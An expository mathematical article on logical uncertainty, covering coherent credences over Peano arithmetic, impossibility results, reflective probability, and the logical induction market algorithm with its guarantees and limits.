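- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that the credences of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, so every sentence that PA refutes gets 0. If PA proves φ → ψ, then ψ gets at least as much credence as φ. Sentences that PA leaves open can have credences between 0 and 1. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of complete, consistent theories that extend PA. The credence of φ is the total weight of the theories that contain it.

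The usual argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B, although PA proves A → B. At prices it considers fair, it will buy a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if A is true, and sell a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if B is true, which leaves it down 0.30. If A is true, so is B, and the two payouts cancel. If A is false, the agent receives nothing and may still have to pay 1 on B. Either way, it loses at least 0.30.

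To see that no program can compute a coherent assignment, suppose that a program C could. Given any sentence, C stops and prints a fraction within 1/4 of the sentence's credence. We can turn C into a separator, a program that outputs "theorem" if C prints more than 1/2 and "refutable" otherwise. Every theorem of PA has credence 1, so C prints at least 3/4 and the separator is correct. Every refutable sentence has credence 0, so C prints at most 1/4 and the separator is again correct. It may output either label for sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

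But no such separator exists if PA is consistent. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which PA proves

D ↔ "the separator answers 'refutable' when given D".

The separator must stop with one of its two answers. If it answers "refutable", PA can reproduce the run and prove that it gave this answer. This proves D, so the separator is wrong. If it answers "theorem", PA can prove that too. This refutes D, so the separator is wrong again. Therefore C cannot exist.

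The same sentence shows that the error must be at least 1/2. If a program prints a credence for every sentence, there is a sentence D that PA proves but the program gives at most 1/2, or that PA refutes but the program gives more than 1/2. The coherent value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The proof or refutation of D is little more than a record of the program's own run, so the error does not depend on some deep unprovable truth.

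Even a computable coherent assignment would be a poor model of a bounded agent, because a coherent agent is logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherence as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever.

### Certainty about every arithmetical truth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of confirmation to meet two requirements. Its language should be rich enough for all of empirical science, and its probabilities should be accessible enough to serve as the design of a "learning machine". In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) investigate whether any theory can meet both.

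They begin with the framework of Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. Its language is arithmetic plus some empirical vocabulary for sentences such as "swan number n is white", and the numbers are always the ordinary natural numbers. Credences must satisfy three conditions.

- (G1) A sentence has credence 1 if it is true however the empirical facts turn out. This covers every truth of arithmetic, provable or not.
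- (G2) If two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.
- (G3) The credence that some number has property A is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that at least one of the numbers up to n has it.

G3 is known as Gaifman's condition. Together with G2, it also implies that the credence that every number has A is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that all numbers up to n have it. This makes it an attractive account of induction, because an agent's credence in a general law then depends entirely on its credences about the instances.

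No formula of arithmetic can define an assignment that meets all three conditions. By G1, a true statement of arithmetic has credence 1. A false statement has credence 0, because its negation is true and so has credence 1. A statement is therefore true exactly when its credence is 1. If a formula defined the credences, another formula could use it to define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Because arithmetic cannot define such an assignment, no program can compute it.

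Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed a narrower test. They count an assignment as definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 50 is white and swan 51 is not", because these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers. A rich language was meant to allow credences about more complicated hypotheses, which this test leaves out.

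An agent that satisfies G3 will be certain of every truth of arithmetic even if we require it to be certain only of what PA proves. Suppose a program can check whether any given number has property A. If every number has A, PA proves each instance, so the agent is certain that all numbers up to n have A, for every n. G3 then makes it certain that every number has A, even if PA cannot prove it. If some number lacks A, PA proves that, and the agent gives the general claim credence 0. So the agent is right about all statements with one quantifier ("every number" or "some number"). The same step extends this to statements with two quantifiers, then three, and so on through all of arithmetic.

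The AI researcher Abram Demski gave this argument in July 2013 in a mailing-list thread, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (Laurent, 2013), about work by Marcus Hutter. Hutter replied that his assignment was a model of induction, not meant to capture uncertainty about unprovable statements. He saw it as an uncomputable gold standard for practical methods to approximate, and said he knew of no other method that handles general hypotheses correctly. That is a fair defence of a theory of scientific induction, but it does not give an agent that has run out of time a credence for S. G3 also prevents the agent from giving positive credence to every consistent statement. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA, but G3 forces its credence to 0. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) discusses this conflict.

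Deleting G3 changes nothing, because Mercier and colleagues show that G1 and G2 already imply it as long as the only numbers are the ordinary ones. They therefore replace truth with provability in both conditions, which gives the definition of coherence from Garrabrant and colleagues. No program can compute a coherent assignment, but a program can approach some coherent assignments in the limit.

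The construction goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. The result is a complete, consistent theory, and giving credence 1 to everything in it and 0 to everything else is coherent. A program cannot tell that a sentence will never be refuted, but it can accept the sentence until it finds a refutation and then revise what it has accepted. It revises its decision on each sentence only finitely often. Averaging several such theories, built from different assumptions about the empirical facts, gives credences between 0 and 1 that an agent can update on evidence.

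The agent cannot tell when the program's answers have stopped changing. Mercier and colleagues compare this with large-sample statistics, which also gives guarantees in the limit but usually with a known rate of convergence. Here there is no such rate. The agent cannot even have a program that produces ever better lower bounds on each credence. Because P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), lower bounds for ¬φ would give upper bounds for φ, and the program could wait until the two were close together, which would make the assignment computable.

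Replacing truth with provability can also give the agent false beliefs. If "PA is inconsistent" comes early enough in the list, the construction accepts it, and the agent ends up with what Aaronson calls a "self-hating" theory.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A designer might give up on assigning credences to all of arithmetic and ask only for a program that learns to predict data. Putnam showed in 1963 that no such program can learn every pattern that a program can generate.

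Let L be a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each new bit, prints the probability that it will be 1. L learns a sequence if it eventually gives the correct next bit a high probability and continues to do so. Now suppose each bit of a sequence is chosen by running L on the bits so far. The next bit is 0 if L gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence by running L and making one comparison per bit. But L never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence. After 1,000 bits, it has given the actual sequence a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is no better than guessing by tossing a coin.

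This applies the trick behind the sentence D to an endless series of questions. PA can settle each question, such as whether the thousandth bit is 1, by running the program. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) concludes from negative results of this kind that no computable, implementable algorithm can learn all computable data.

One response is to give up computability. Ray Solomonoff's method combines the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. It can learn every computable sequence, but, as Hutter notes in the thread, a program can only approach its predictions in the limit. A bounded agent has to give up universality instead. It can still learn every sequence that programs of limited size can generate within a fixed time, if it has enough time to run them all and discard those that make mistakes. The sequence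 that defeats L is not among these, because generating it requires running L itself.

### Learning from examples has a price

Gaifman's condition makes an agent certain of every arithmetical truth, which is far more than a limited agent needs. A more modest aim is to get the simplest "for all" statements right, those of the form "every number passes this check", where a program can complete the check for each number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one example. Another is the claim that a particular machine runs forever, since a program can check whether the machine is still running after any given number of steps.

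It seems reasonable that an agent's credence in a true "for all" statement should approach 1 as it checks more cases. Such an agent would eventually become confident that the 215-state machine from the Busy Beaver research runs forever, although ZF cannot prove it. Will Sawin and Demski proved that an agent must give something up to have this property. They obtained the result at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives the abstract.

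The result concerns "for all, there exists" statements, which have the form "for every number there is another such that the pair passes a check." The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes is an example, since it means that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. Sawin and Demski showed that if a computable process has credences that converge to a coherent assignment and approach 1 on every true "for all" statement, it must give arbitrarily low credence in the limit to some short, true "for all, there exists" statements.

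A diagonal argument shows why. Let Mₙ(φ) be the process's credence in φ at stage n, and let P(φ) be the limit. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence E for which PA proves

E ↔ "for every m ≥ 1 there is an n > m with Mₙ(E) < 1/m".

Suppose E is false. Then for some number k, Mₙ(E) is at least 1/k at every stage n after k. This is a true "for all" statement, and a program can check each stage, so the process's credence in it approaches 1. The statement implies that E is false, so coherence requires P(E) = 0. But credences that never fall below 1/k after stage k cannot approach 0, which is a contradiction, so E must be true. Then for every m, the process's credence in E falls below 1/m at some stage after m. Since the credences converge, their limit must be 0.

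So the process ends up certain that a true statement is false. In the limit, Bayesian updating cannot correct the mistake, because a statement with credence 0 stays at 0 after the agent updates on any evidence that had positive credence. This defeats much of the purpose of using probabilities, which was to let the agent remain unsure where it has no proof. To avoid this, a designer must either let the agent doubt certain true "for all" statements forever or give up part of coherence. For example, the designer could let the credences of a statement and its negation sum to less than 1 when no bet on the statement would ever pay out.

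### A probability that describes itself

An agent that plans ahead has to reason about its own beliefs, so we want a language that can describe the agent's credences in that language's own sentences. Tarski's theorem rules this out for truth, but in 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that it is nearly possible for probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

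They add a symbol P to the language to stand for the agent's credences, including its credences in sentences that themselves contain P. Ideally the agent would know each of these credences exactly, but that leads to a contradiction. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If the agent's credence in G is 1, it knows this and so knows that G is false, which makes its credence 0. If its credence is below 1, it knows that too and so knows that G is true, which makes its credence 1.

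Christiano and his co-authors therefore require slightly less. Their reflection principle states that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent can be certain that each of its credences lies within any interval around the actual value, however narrow, but it need not know the value exactly. This margin lets it hold a consistent credence in a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) < 0.3". If the agent's credence in H were above 0.3, it would be certain of that and so certain that H is false, making its credence 0. If its credence were below 0.3, it would be certain that H is true, making its credence 1. The credence must therefore be exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that this credence lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and between any closer limits around 0.3, but it is unsure whether the credence is below 0.3. It gives that possibility a credence of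 0.3, which matches its credence in H, as the equivalence requires.

Older ways around Tarski's theorem give up more. One describes each language only in a richer language, so that no language describes itself. Another leaves sentences like the liar without a truth value, but sets no limit on how many others also lack one. With the reflection principle, every sentence has a credence and the agent can discuss all of them in one language.

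The proof that such an assignment exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It matches each coherent assignment Q for the extended language with all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "the credence of φ is between a and b" about Q. An assignment that is matched with itself is a fixed point, and it has the desired property because it gives probability 1 to the true statements of this form about its own credences. The set of assignments and the matching meet the theorem's geometrical conditions, so at least one fixed point exists. The theorem gives no way to find it, and a better proof could not supply an algorithm for calculating its credences, because no program can compute a coherent assignment.

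The agent also has some odd beliefs. Under the reflection principle, its credence in G (the sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1") must be 1, since any lower credence would make it certain of G. The agent is therefore certain that its credence in G is below 1, but by reflection it is also certain that this credence is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. It must conclude that its credence falls short of 1 by an amount smaller than every ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that every coherent assignment satisfying the principle therefore gives probability 0 to the ordinary natural numbers. Such an assignment puts all its probability on non-standard versions, which satisfy PA's axioms but contain additional, infinitely large numbers. The problem comes from combining infinitely many certainties. If probabilities only have to add up over finitely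 many alternatives, one can define a measure on theories of the ordinary numbers that keeps a version of the principle.

The agent also cannot believe that it satisfies the principle. If it assumed that its credences were coherent and reflective, it could repeat the argument above and conclude that P(G) = 1, which would make G false. But it is certain that G is true. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the agent must therefore give credence 0 to being both coherent and reflective, even though it is both.

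### Coherence over what the agent has worked out

All of these assignments assume that the agent has, at least in the limit, the beliefs of someone who has finished thinking. The philosopher Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) instead considers a person who is still thinking and has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The standard theory would require this person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Hacking proposed applying the rules of probability only to the logical relations that a person knows about. The person need not be certain of a theorem before recognising it as one, and may change credences after thinking as well as after observing.

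Gaifman took a similar view in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. He required coherence only within a limited collection of sentences the agent is considering, relative to the deductions it has made so far. Both proposals suit a bounded agent because a program can check a finite set of credences against a finite set of known results.

On this view, an agent may hold credences of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B until it proves A → B. It must then change at least one of them. If it had treated A and B as independent, it can do this by ruling out the case where A is true and B is false, which had a credence of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Rescaling the remaining cases to sum to 1 lowers the credence in A to 0.28/0.58, or about 0.48, and raises the credence in B to 0.40/0.58, or about 0.69.

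Before the agent finds the proof, someone who already has it can still win 0.30 from the agent for certain. Hacking's view makes this easier to accept. A bettor who knows more about the horses can also expect to win money from the agent, and we would call the agent ignorant rather than irrational.

A more serious problem is that local coherence permits too much. Suppose the agent knows that a remote digit of π must be one of the ten digits, but has no time to calculate it. Local coherence requires only that its ten credences sum to 1. The agent may give 0.99 to the digit being 7, even if it has calculated a million earlier digits and found each digit about equally often. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to processes that have to be certain only of theorems with short proofs. Such a process can have an arbitrary credence in a statement until it finds a proof. If the statement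 is about a program's output, the process may reach a reasonable credence only after running the program, when it no longer needs one.

Mercier and colleagues face the same difficulty at the end of their paper. They suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned A and A → B. But they point out that if credences ignore all logical relations between sentences, there is little reason to assign them to sentences of a logical language.

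Updating on theorems as they arrive also lets others manipulate the agent's credences. Proving A → B lowered the agent's credence in A, and someone could lower it further by showing the agent correct proofs of more surprising consequences of A. Some people similarly begin to doubt the axiom of choice when they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, by which a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that form two balls of the original size. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that, for a broad class of computable credences, someone who chooses which theorems the agent sees can push its credence in a statement up or down as far as they like.

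*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way to prevent this. His agent expects to see sentences drawn at random, each with its own fixed positive chance. It rules out only sentences that contradict earlier ones by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". As long as the sentences so far leave S open, the chance that the next one is S never falls below S's fixed chance, and the same holds for "not S". The agent's credence in S therefore stays between fixed bounds, whichever theorems someone chooses to show it. The credences also converge to a coherent assignment. But convergence alone allows them to be poor for a very long time, so this does not answer Garrabrant and colleagues. Logical inductors are also coherent only in the limit, but they must meet stricter requirements along the way.

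| Proposal | What it drops | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaifman and Snir's three conditions | Any definition of the credences within arithmetic | Certainty about all arithmetical truths; general laws that follow their instances |
| Provability-based credences of Mercier and colleagues | Computability, Gaifman's condition and certainty about unprovable truths | Coherence with PA; approximations that converge, at an unknown rate |
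| A computable learner, after Putnam's argument | The ability to learn every computable sequence | Predictions that a program can calculate; success on a limited class of sequences |
| Credences that converge to 1 on all true "for all" statements (Sawin and Demski) | Reasonable credences in some true "for all, there exists" statements | Coherence in the limit; learning from examples for the simplest general statements |
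| The reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors | Exact self-knowledge, computability and belief in its own reflectiveness | Coherence; knowledge of its own credences to within any margin |
| Local coherence (Hacking; Gaifman in 2004) | Certainty about theorems not yet proved; most guidance before a proof | Computability; coherence over what the agent has worked out |
| Eisenstat's random series of sentences | Coherence at every finite stage | Coherence in the limit; protection against selective presentation of theorems |

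## How can beliefs improve faster than proofs arrive?

Suppose a slow program has printed 0, 1 or 2 on each of its first thousand inputs. PA can prove what it prints on the next input, but the shortest proof may be little more than a record of the run, which could take years. Most people who had seen the first thousand outputs would expect another 0, 1 or 2 long before the run finished. Local coherence permits both this expectation and the opposite one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a reasoner can meet only if it eventually picks up such patterns, and gave a program that meets it.

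Agents that act on proofs have a similar need, because they can only distinguish statements they have proved within their budget from those they haven't. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to provide degrees of belief in between.

### Sentences as shares

The standard is defined in terms of a market in sentences. A share in φ pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares at that price. The price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A second program, the deductive process, lists theorems. By day n it might have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

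A trader is a betting strategy that a program can compute efficiently. On day n the program must output how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, in time that grows at most polynomially with n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). The order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly.

Some shares will never pay out, because PA neither proves nor refutes the sentences they are tied to. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if the labels obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make every theorem listed so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, stays above some fixed level but has no upper limit. A computable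 sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has spent 50 and owns shares worth 100. After that, each share it buys adds a certain profit of 0.50. The trader never risked more than 50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

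A trader can also profit without learning whether a sentence is true. If the reasoner prices both φ and its negation at 0.60, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes 1 and keeps 0.20. To make the order continuous, the trader can sell as many shares of each as the amount by which the sum of the two prices exceeds 1. At these prices it sells 0.2 of each and gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for certain. If the reasoner repeated the mistake forever, these gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can make a mistake of this size about φ on only finitely many days.

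This also works for sentences that PA leaves open. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 cost 5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the twenty shares together are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

By the usual betting argument for coherence, an agent is irrational if it accepts bets that guarantee a loss. Logical induction requires only that no bettor with limited computing time can win money from the agent without limit. Someone who finds a proof first can still win some money from a logical inductor.

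### How the algorithm sets its prices

The reasoner must set prices that none of the infinitely many efficient traders can exploit. The algorithm combines these traders into one and, each day, finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

1. The algorithm lists the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when the time its polynomial allows runs out. A program that has not produced a valid order by then places none. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list, and the kth one starts trading on day k.
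2. It caps their budgets. For each trader it makes one copy that can lose at most 1, another that can lose at most 2, and so on. Whenever an order could take a copy past its limit in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down.
3. It adds the copies together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The combined trader can then lose at most 2 in total. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. That copy's weight never changes, so its unlimited gains would make the combined trader's gains unlimited as well.
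4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, whichever world is the true one. Over all days these gains add up to at most 1. The combined trader therefore fails to exploit the market, and so does every efficient trader.

The trader's order depends on the prices, so we need to show that the prices in step 4 exist. Given any prices for the sentences it trades, we can raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. Because orders are continuous, so is this adjustment, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys φ only if its price is already 1, since otherwise the adjustment would have raised it, and likewise sells φ only if its price is already 0. The trader cannot gain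 from either trade, because a share never pays more than 1 and selling at 0 brings in nothing. For instance, if the trader would buy 0.7 − x shares at price x, the price settles at 0.7 and no shares change hands. A program can get close enough to such prices by trying one set of fractions after another.

The algorithm itself uses the list of theorems only to apply the budgets. A new theorem rules out the worlds in which it is false. A trader that bet on the theorem no longer has to reserve money to cover losses in those worlds and can bet more, while a trader that bet against it cannot win back its stake. Over time, traders whose bets turn out well gain influence over the prices.

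### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share low and sell it high, gaining at least 0.20 per round without ever holding more than one share. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. This is compatible with the proof that no program can compute a coherent assignment, because a program can compute each day's prices but not their limits.

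Eisenstat's random series of sentences also converges to coherent credences, and so does a method that Demski published in 2012, but the credences of logical inductors become reasonable earlier. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can efficiently write down, however hard they are to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

In the opening example, φₙ is "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n". If the program always does so, each φₙ is provable, even if PA cannot prove the general rule. The proof of φₙ might not appear until day 2ⁿ or much later, but from some point on the inductor gives each φₙ a price near 1 by day n. Otherwise the price of φₙ on day n would fall below some level, say 0.9, infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the proof, collect 1 and then do the same again. It would never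 have more than 1 at stake and would gain at least 0.10 each time. "Logical Induction" compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Inductors learn relations between sentences in the same way. Even if the inductor cannot predict which of the three numbers the program will print on input n, its prices for the three possibilities eventually sum to about 1. The same holds for any linear relation that an efficient program can write down. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually sum to about 3.

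Local coherence allowed a credence of 0.99 that a remote digit of π is 7, but a logical inductor does better. Let φₙ be the statement that the digit of π at the nth position given by the Ackermann function is a 7. These positions grow so fast that the fourth is already a number far too long to write out. Assume, as most mathematicians would expect, that no rule available to an efficient trader can pick out an endless selection of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n approaches 0.10 as n grows.

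To see why, suppose the price were 0.13 infinitely often. A trader could sell a thousand shares at that price for 130 and pay out only about 100, because about a tenth of the shares pay 1. To limit its possible losses, the trader has to let earlier bets settle before making new ones. Its profit would therefore build slowly, since these digits take an extraordinarily long time to calculate. But the profit would still grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep making the mistake. The price of each φₙ eventually moves to 0 or 1, when the deductive process reaches the digit.

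A logical inductor can have a poor track record even when its prices are right. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at 0.50. But by the end of the block of 1,000, that block makes up 90% of all the sentences, so at least 90% of them are true or at least 90% are false. The calibration theorem allows for this because it only says that if the frequency of truth among sentences priced near 0.80 converges, it converges to about 80%. In examples like this one, the frequency swings back and forth forever.

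### Beliefs about axioms and about itself

If PA is consistent, a logical inductor for PA becomes confident that PA has no contradiction up to any computable bound on proof length. Take any computable function f, however fast it grows, and let φₙ be "no proof in PA with f(n) or fewer symbols leads to a contradiction". The inductor's credence in φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Each φₙ is provable if PA is consistent, so this is another case of learning a provable pattern. Assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would give the same result, but an inductor can also identify inconsistent theories early. If an efficient program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is much too long to find by then.

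The price of the general statement "PA is consistent", by contrast, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which is not guaranteed to be high. The same is true of every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Suppose the price of such a sentence φ approached 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 1/2, another when the price fell to 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on. It would spend at most 1 in total, but the number of its shares would grow without limit, and at every stage some plausible world would make each share worth 1. In the limit, the price of φ is also at least some constant times 2 to the power −K, where K is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints φ. An inductor can therefore keep some credence in simple open statements and adopt one as a new axiom by conditioning on it, which gives a logical inductor for PA with that axiom added.

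Inductors also treat programs that run forever this way. A logical inductor for ZF would come to expect that the 215-state machine from the Busy Beaver research will not halt within any computable time limit, but it would never become certain that the machine runs forever. Inductors avoid Sawin and Demski's impossibility result because they remain unsure about some true "for all" statements, and so do not satisfy Gaifman's condition.

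The inductor's own prices are outputs of a program, so it can price sentences about them. Suppose χₙ is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". If the price is 0.75, the sentence is true and buyers gain 0.25 a share; if it is 0.85, the sentence is false and sellers gain 0.85. A trader that could switch suddenly from buying to selling at 0.8 would leave the market with no stable price. But orders must vary continuously with price, so each trader's buying fades into selling over some narrow range. The price of χₙ on day n therefore approaches 0.8, ending up so close that no efficient trader can exploit knowledge of which side it falls on. The same holds if 0.8 is replaced by any fraction between 0 and 1.

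Over time, a logical inductor's beliefs about its own probabilities become accurate to within a small margin, much as the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors requires. If the probability it assigns to φₙ on day n lies between a and b, and not too close to either, then the probability it assigns to the statement "the probability of φₙ on day n is between a and b" approaches 1 as n grows. Unlike credences that satisfy the reflection principle, these probabilities are computable.

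An inductor also comes to trust its later credences. Let f(n) be a later day. For sentences φₙ that a program can efficiently write down,

credence in φₙ on day n ≈ the credence it expects, on day n, to have in φₙ on day f(n),

and the difference goes to 0 as n grows. An inductor that expected its credence to rise tomorrow would already have raised it today. It also roughly satisfies a stronger condition. If we ask for its credence in φₙ on the assumption that its later credence will be above 0.95, the answer is at least about 0.95. "Above" has to be a gradual threshold here. If φₙ is equivalent to "my later credence in this sentence is below 0.5", then a later credence of exactly 0.5 or more makes φₙ false, and the inductor is right to disagree with its later self. Whether this kind of trust is enough for an agent that has to hand over decisions to its later selves is a separate question.

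### Why Gödel's theorems allow this

In the limit, a logical inductor for PA gives credence 1 to exactly the theorems of PA. It is therefore never certain of PA's consistency, as the second incompleteness theorem would suggest. Before the limit, it can give credence near 1 to a statement it has not proved, but this is a prediction that it can revise.

Löb's theorem does not apply to high credence. Its proof relies on the fact that a system that proves φ and φ → χ also proves χ, but an agent can coherently have a credence of 0.99 in both φ and φ → χ and only 0.98 in χ. The loss grows with each further step, so the theorem's twelve-line derivation fails if "has a credence of at least 0.99" replaces "is provable". An inductor can therefore expect its later credences to be accurate without being forced to believe everything.

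The diagonal argument against computable coherent credences still applies on each day, so the inductor is always wrong by at least 1/2 on some sentence about that day's prices. The deductive process eventually settles that sentence and its price moves to 0 or 1, but by then the same argument applies to new sentences about later prices.

### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no logical inductor has a computable rate of convergence, so no program can tell us in general how long to wait before an inductor's credences are reliable. Suppose a program could tell us, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day after the announced one on which the price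 was 1 − ε or less. Finding such a margin and day would show that φ is not a theorem. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search would succeed. One search would therefore always finish, which is impossible because no program can decide provability in PA.

The guarantees also allow any behaviour for a finite time. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23, or on each of its first billion days. Even the unaltered algorithm gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences each day. Until it reaches φ or its negation, both have price 0, although one of them must be true. An agent that has to act on a particular statement on a particular day therefore cannot use the theorems to judge whether its price for that statement is sensible.

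The running time is also enormous, because the algorithm finds its prices by trying one set after another. With only 30 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101³⁰ sets, or more than 10⁶⁰, and real prices may have to be much finer. The weights cause another delay. The millionth trader in the list starts with a weight below 2 to the power −1,000,000, so when earlier traders bet against it, it may need a very long run of successes before it affects the price. The algorithm also gives users no way to direct it towards a question. It cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision and, unlike Russell and Wefald's agent, it does not estimate the value of a computation.

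Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's method for predicting data. No program can run that method, but it inspired practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggest trying a small version of their algorithm with a limited subject, very simple traders and approximate prices.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the betting test to language models and avoids the limit. It takes a finite set of statements with known logical relations and treats the probability a model gives to an affirmative answer as its credence. The model's exploitability is the largest profit a trader can guarantee while buying or selling at most one share in total. If a model gives 0.60 to both a statement and its negation, a trader can sell half a share of each, so the model's exploitability is 0.10. A model that gives 0.70 to a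 statement in one wording and 0.50 in another is just as exploitable, since the trader can buy half a share at the lower price and sell half at the higher one. The paper also defines weaker versions that restrict which traders are allowed, and proposes the measure as a training objective.

We can calculate this on any day, which is an advantage over a guarantee in the limit. But a calculation from a single day cannot show whether the credences improve in response to results. A model that gave 0.50 to every statement and to its negation would pass both tests, even though its credences contained no information about the subject.

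### Estimates that change with each argument

Mathematicians often form expectations from arguments that are not proofs. A standard example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses this example to introduce a different approach to logical uncertainty.

A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. This estimate uses the presumption of independence, which treats two facts as unrelated until someone points out a relation.

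Further arguments change the estimate. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd. That makes x + 2 twice as likely to be prime as a random number, which doubles the estimate. If x is not a multiple of 3, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. Its chance of not being a multiple of 3 falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which lowers the estimate to 1.5 times the original. The same reasoning about multiples of 5 lowers it to about 1.41 times. Once we include all the primes, the estimate is about 1.32 times the original.

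A new argument can also overturn an estimate. The first step would also predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of x and x + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The original estimate assigned probability 1 to a false claim because it allowed for chance variation but not for the possibility of a missed relation between the numbers.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that does this in general. Their heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and return a best guess. A proof checker, by comparison, accepts or rejects a proof and otherwise has nothing to offer. They list six properties the estimator should have:

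- It gives the correct value for a constant.
- Its estimates add up, so that the estimate for X + Y is the sum of the estimates for X and Y.
- It respects proofs, so an argument that contains a proof that X is at least 0 keeps the estimate for X at 0 or above.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change it.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it.
- It multiplies the estimates for X and Y to get the estimate for XY if no argument gives a reason to think they are related.

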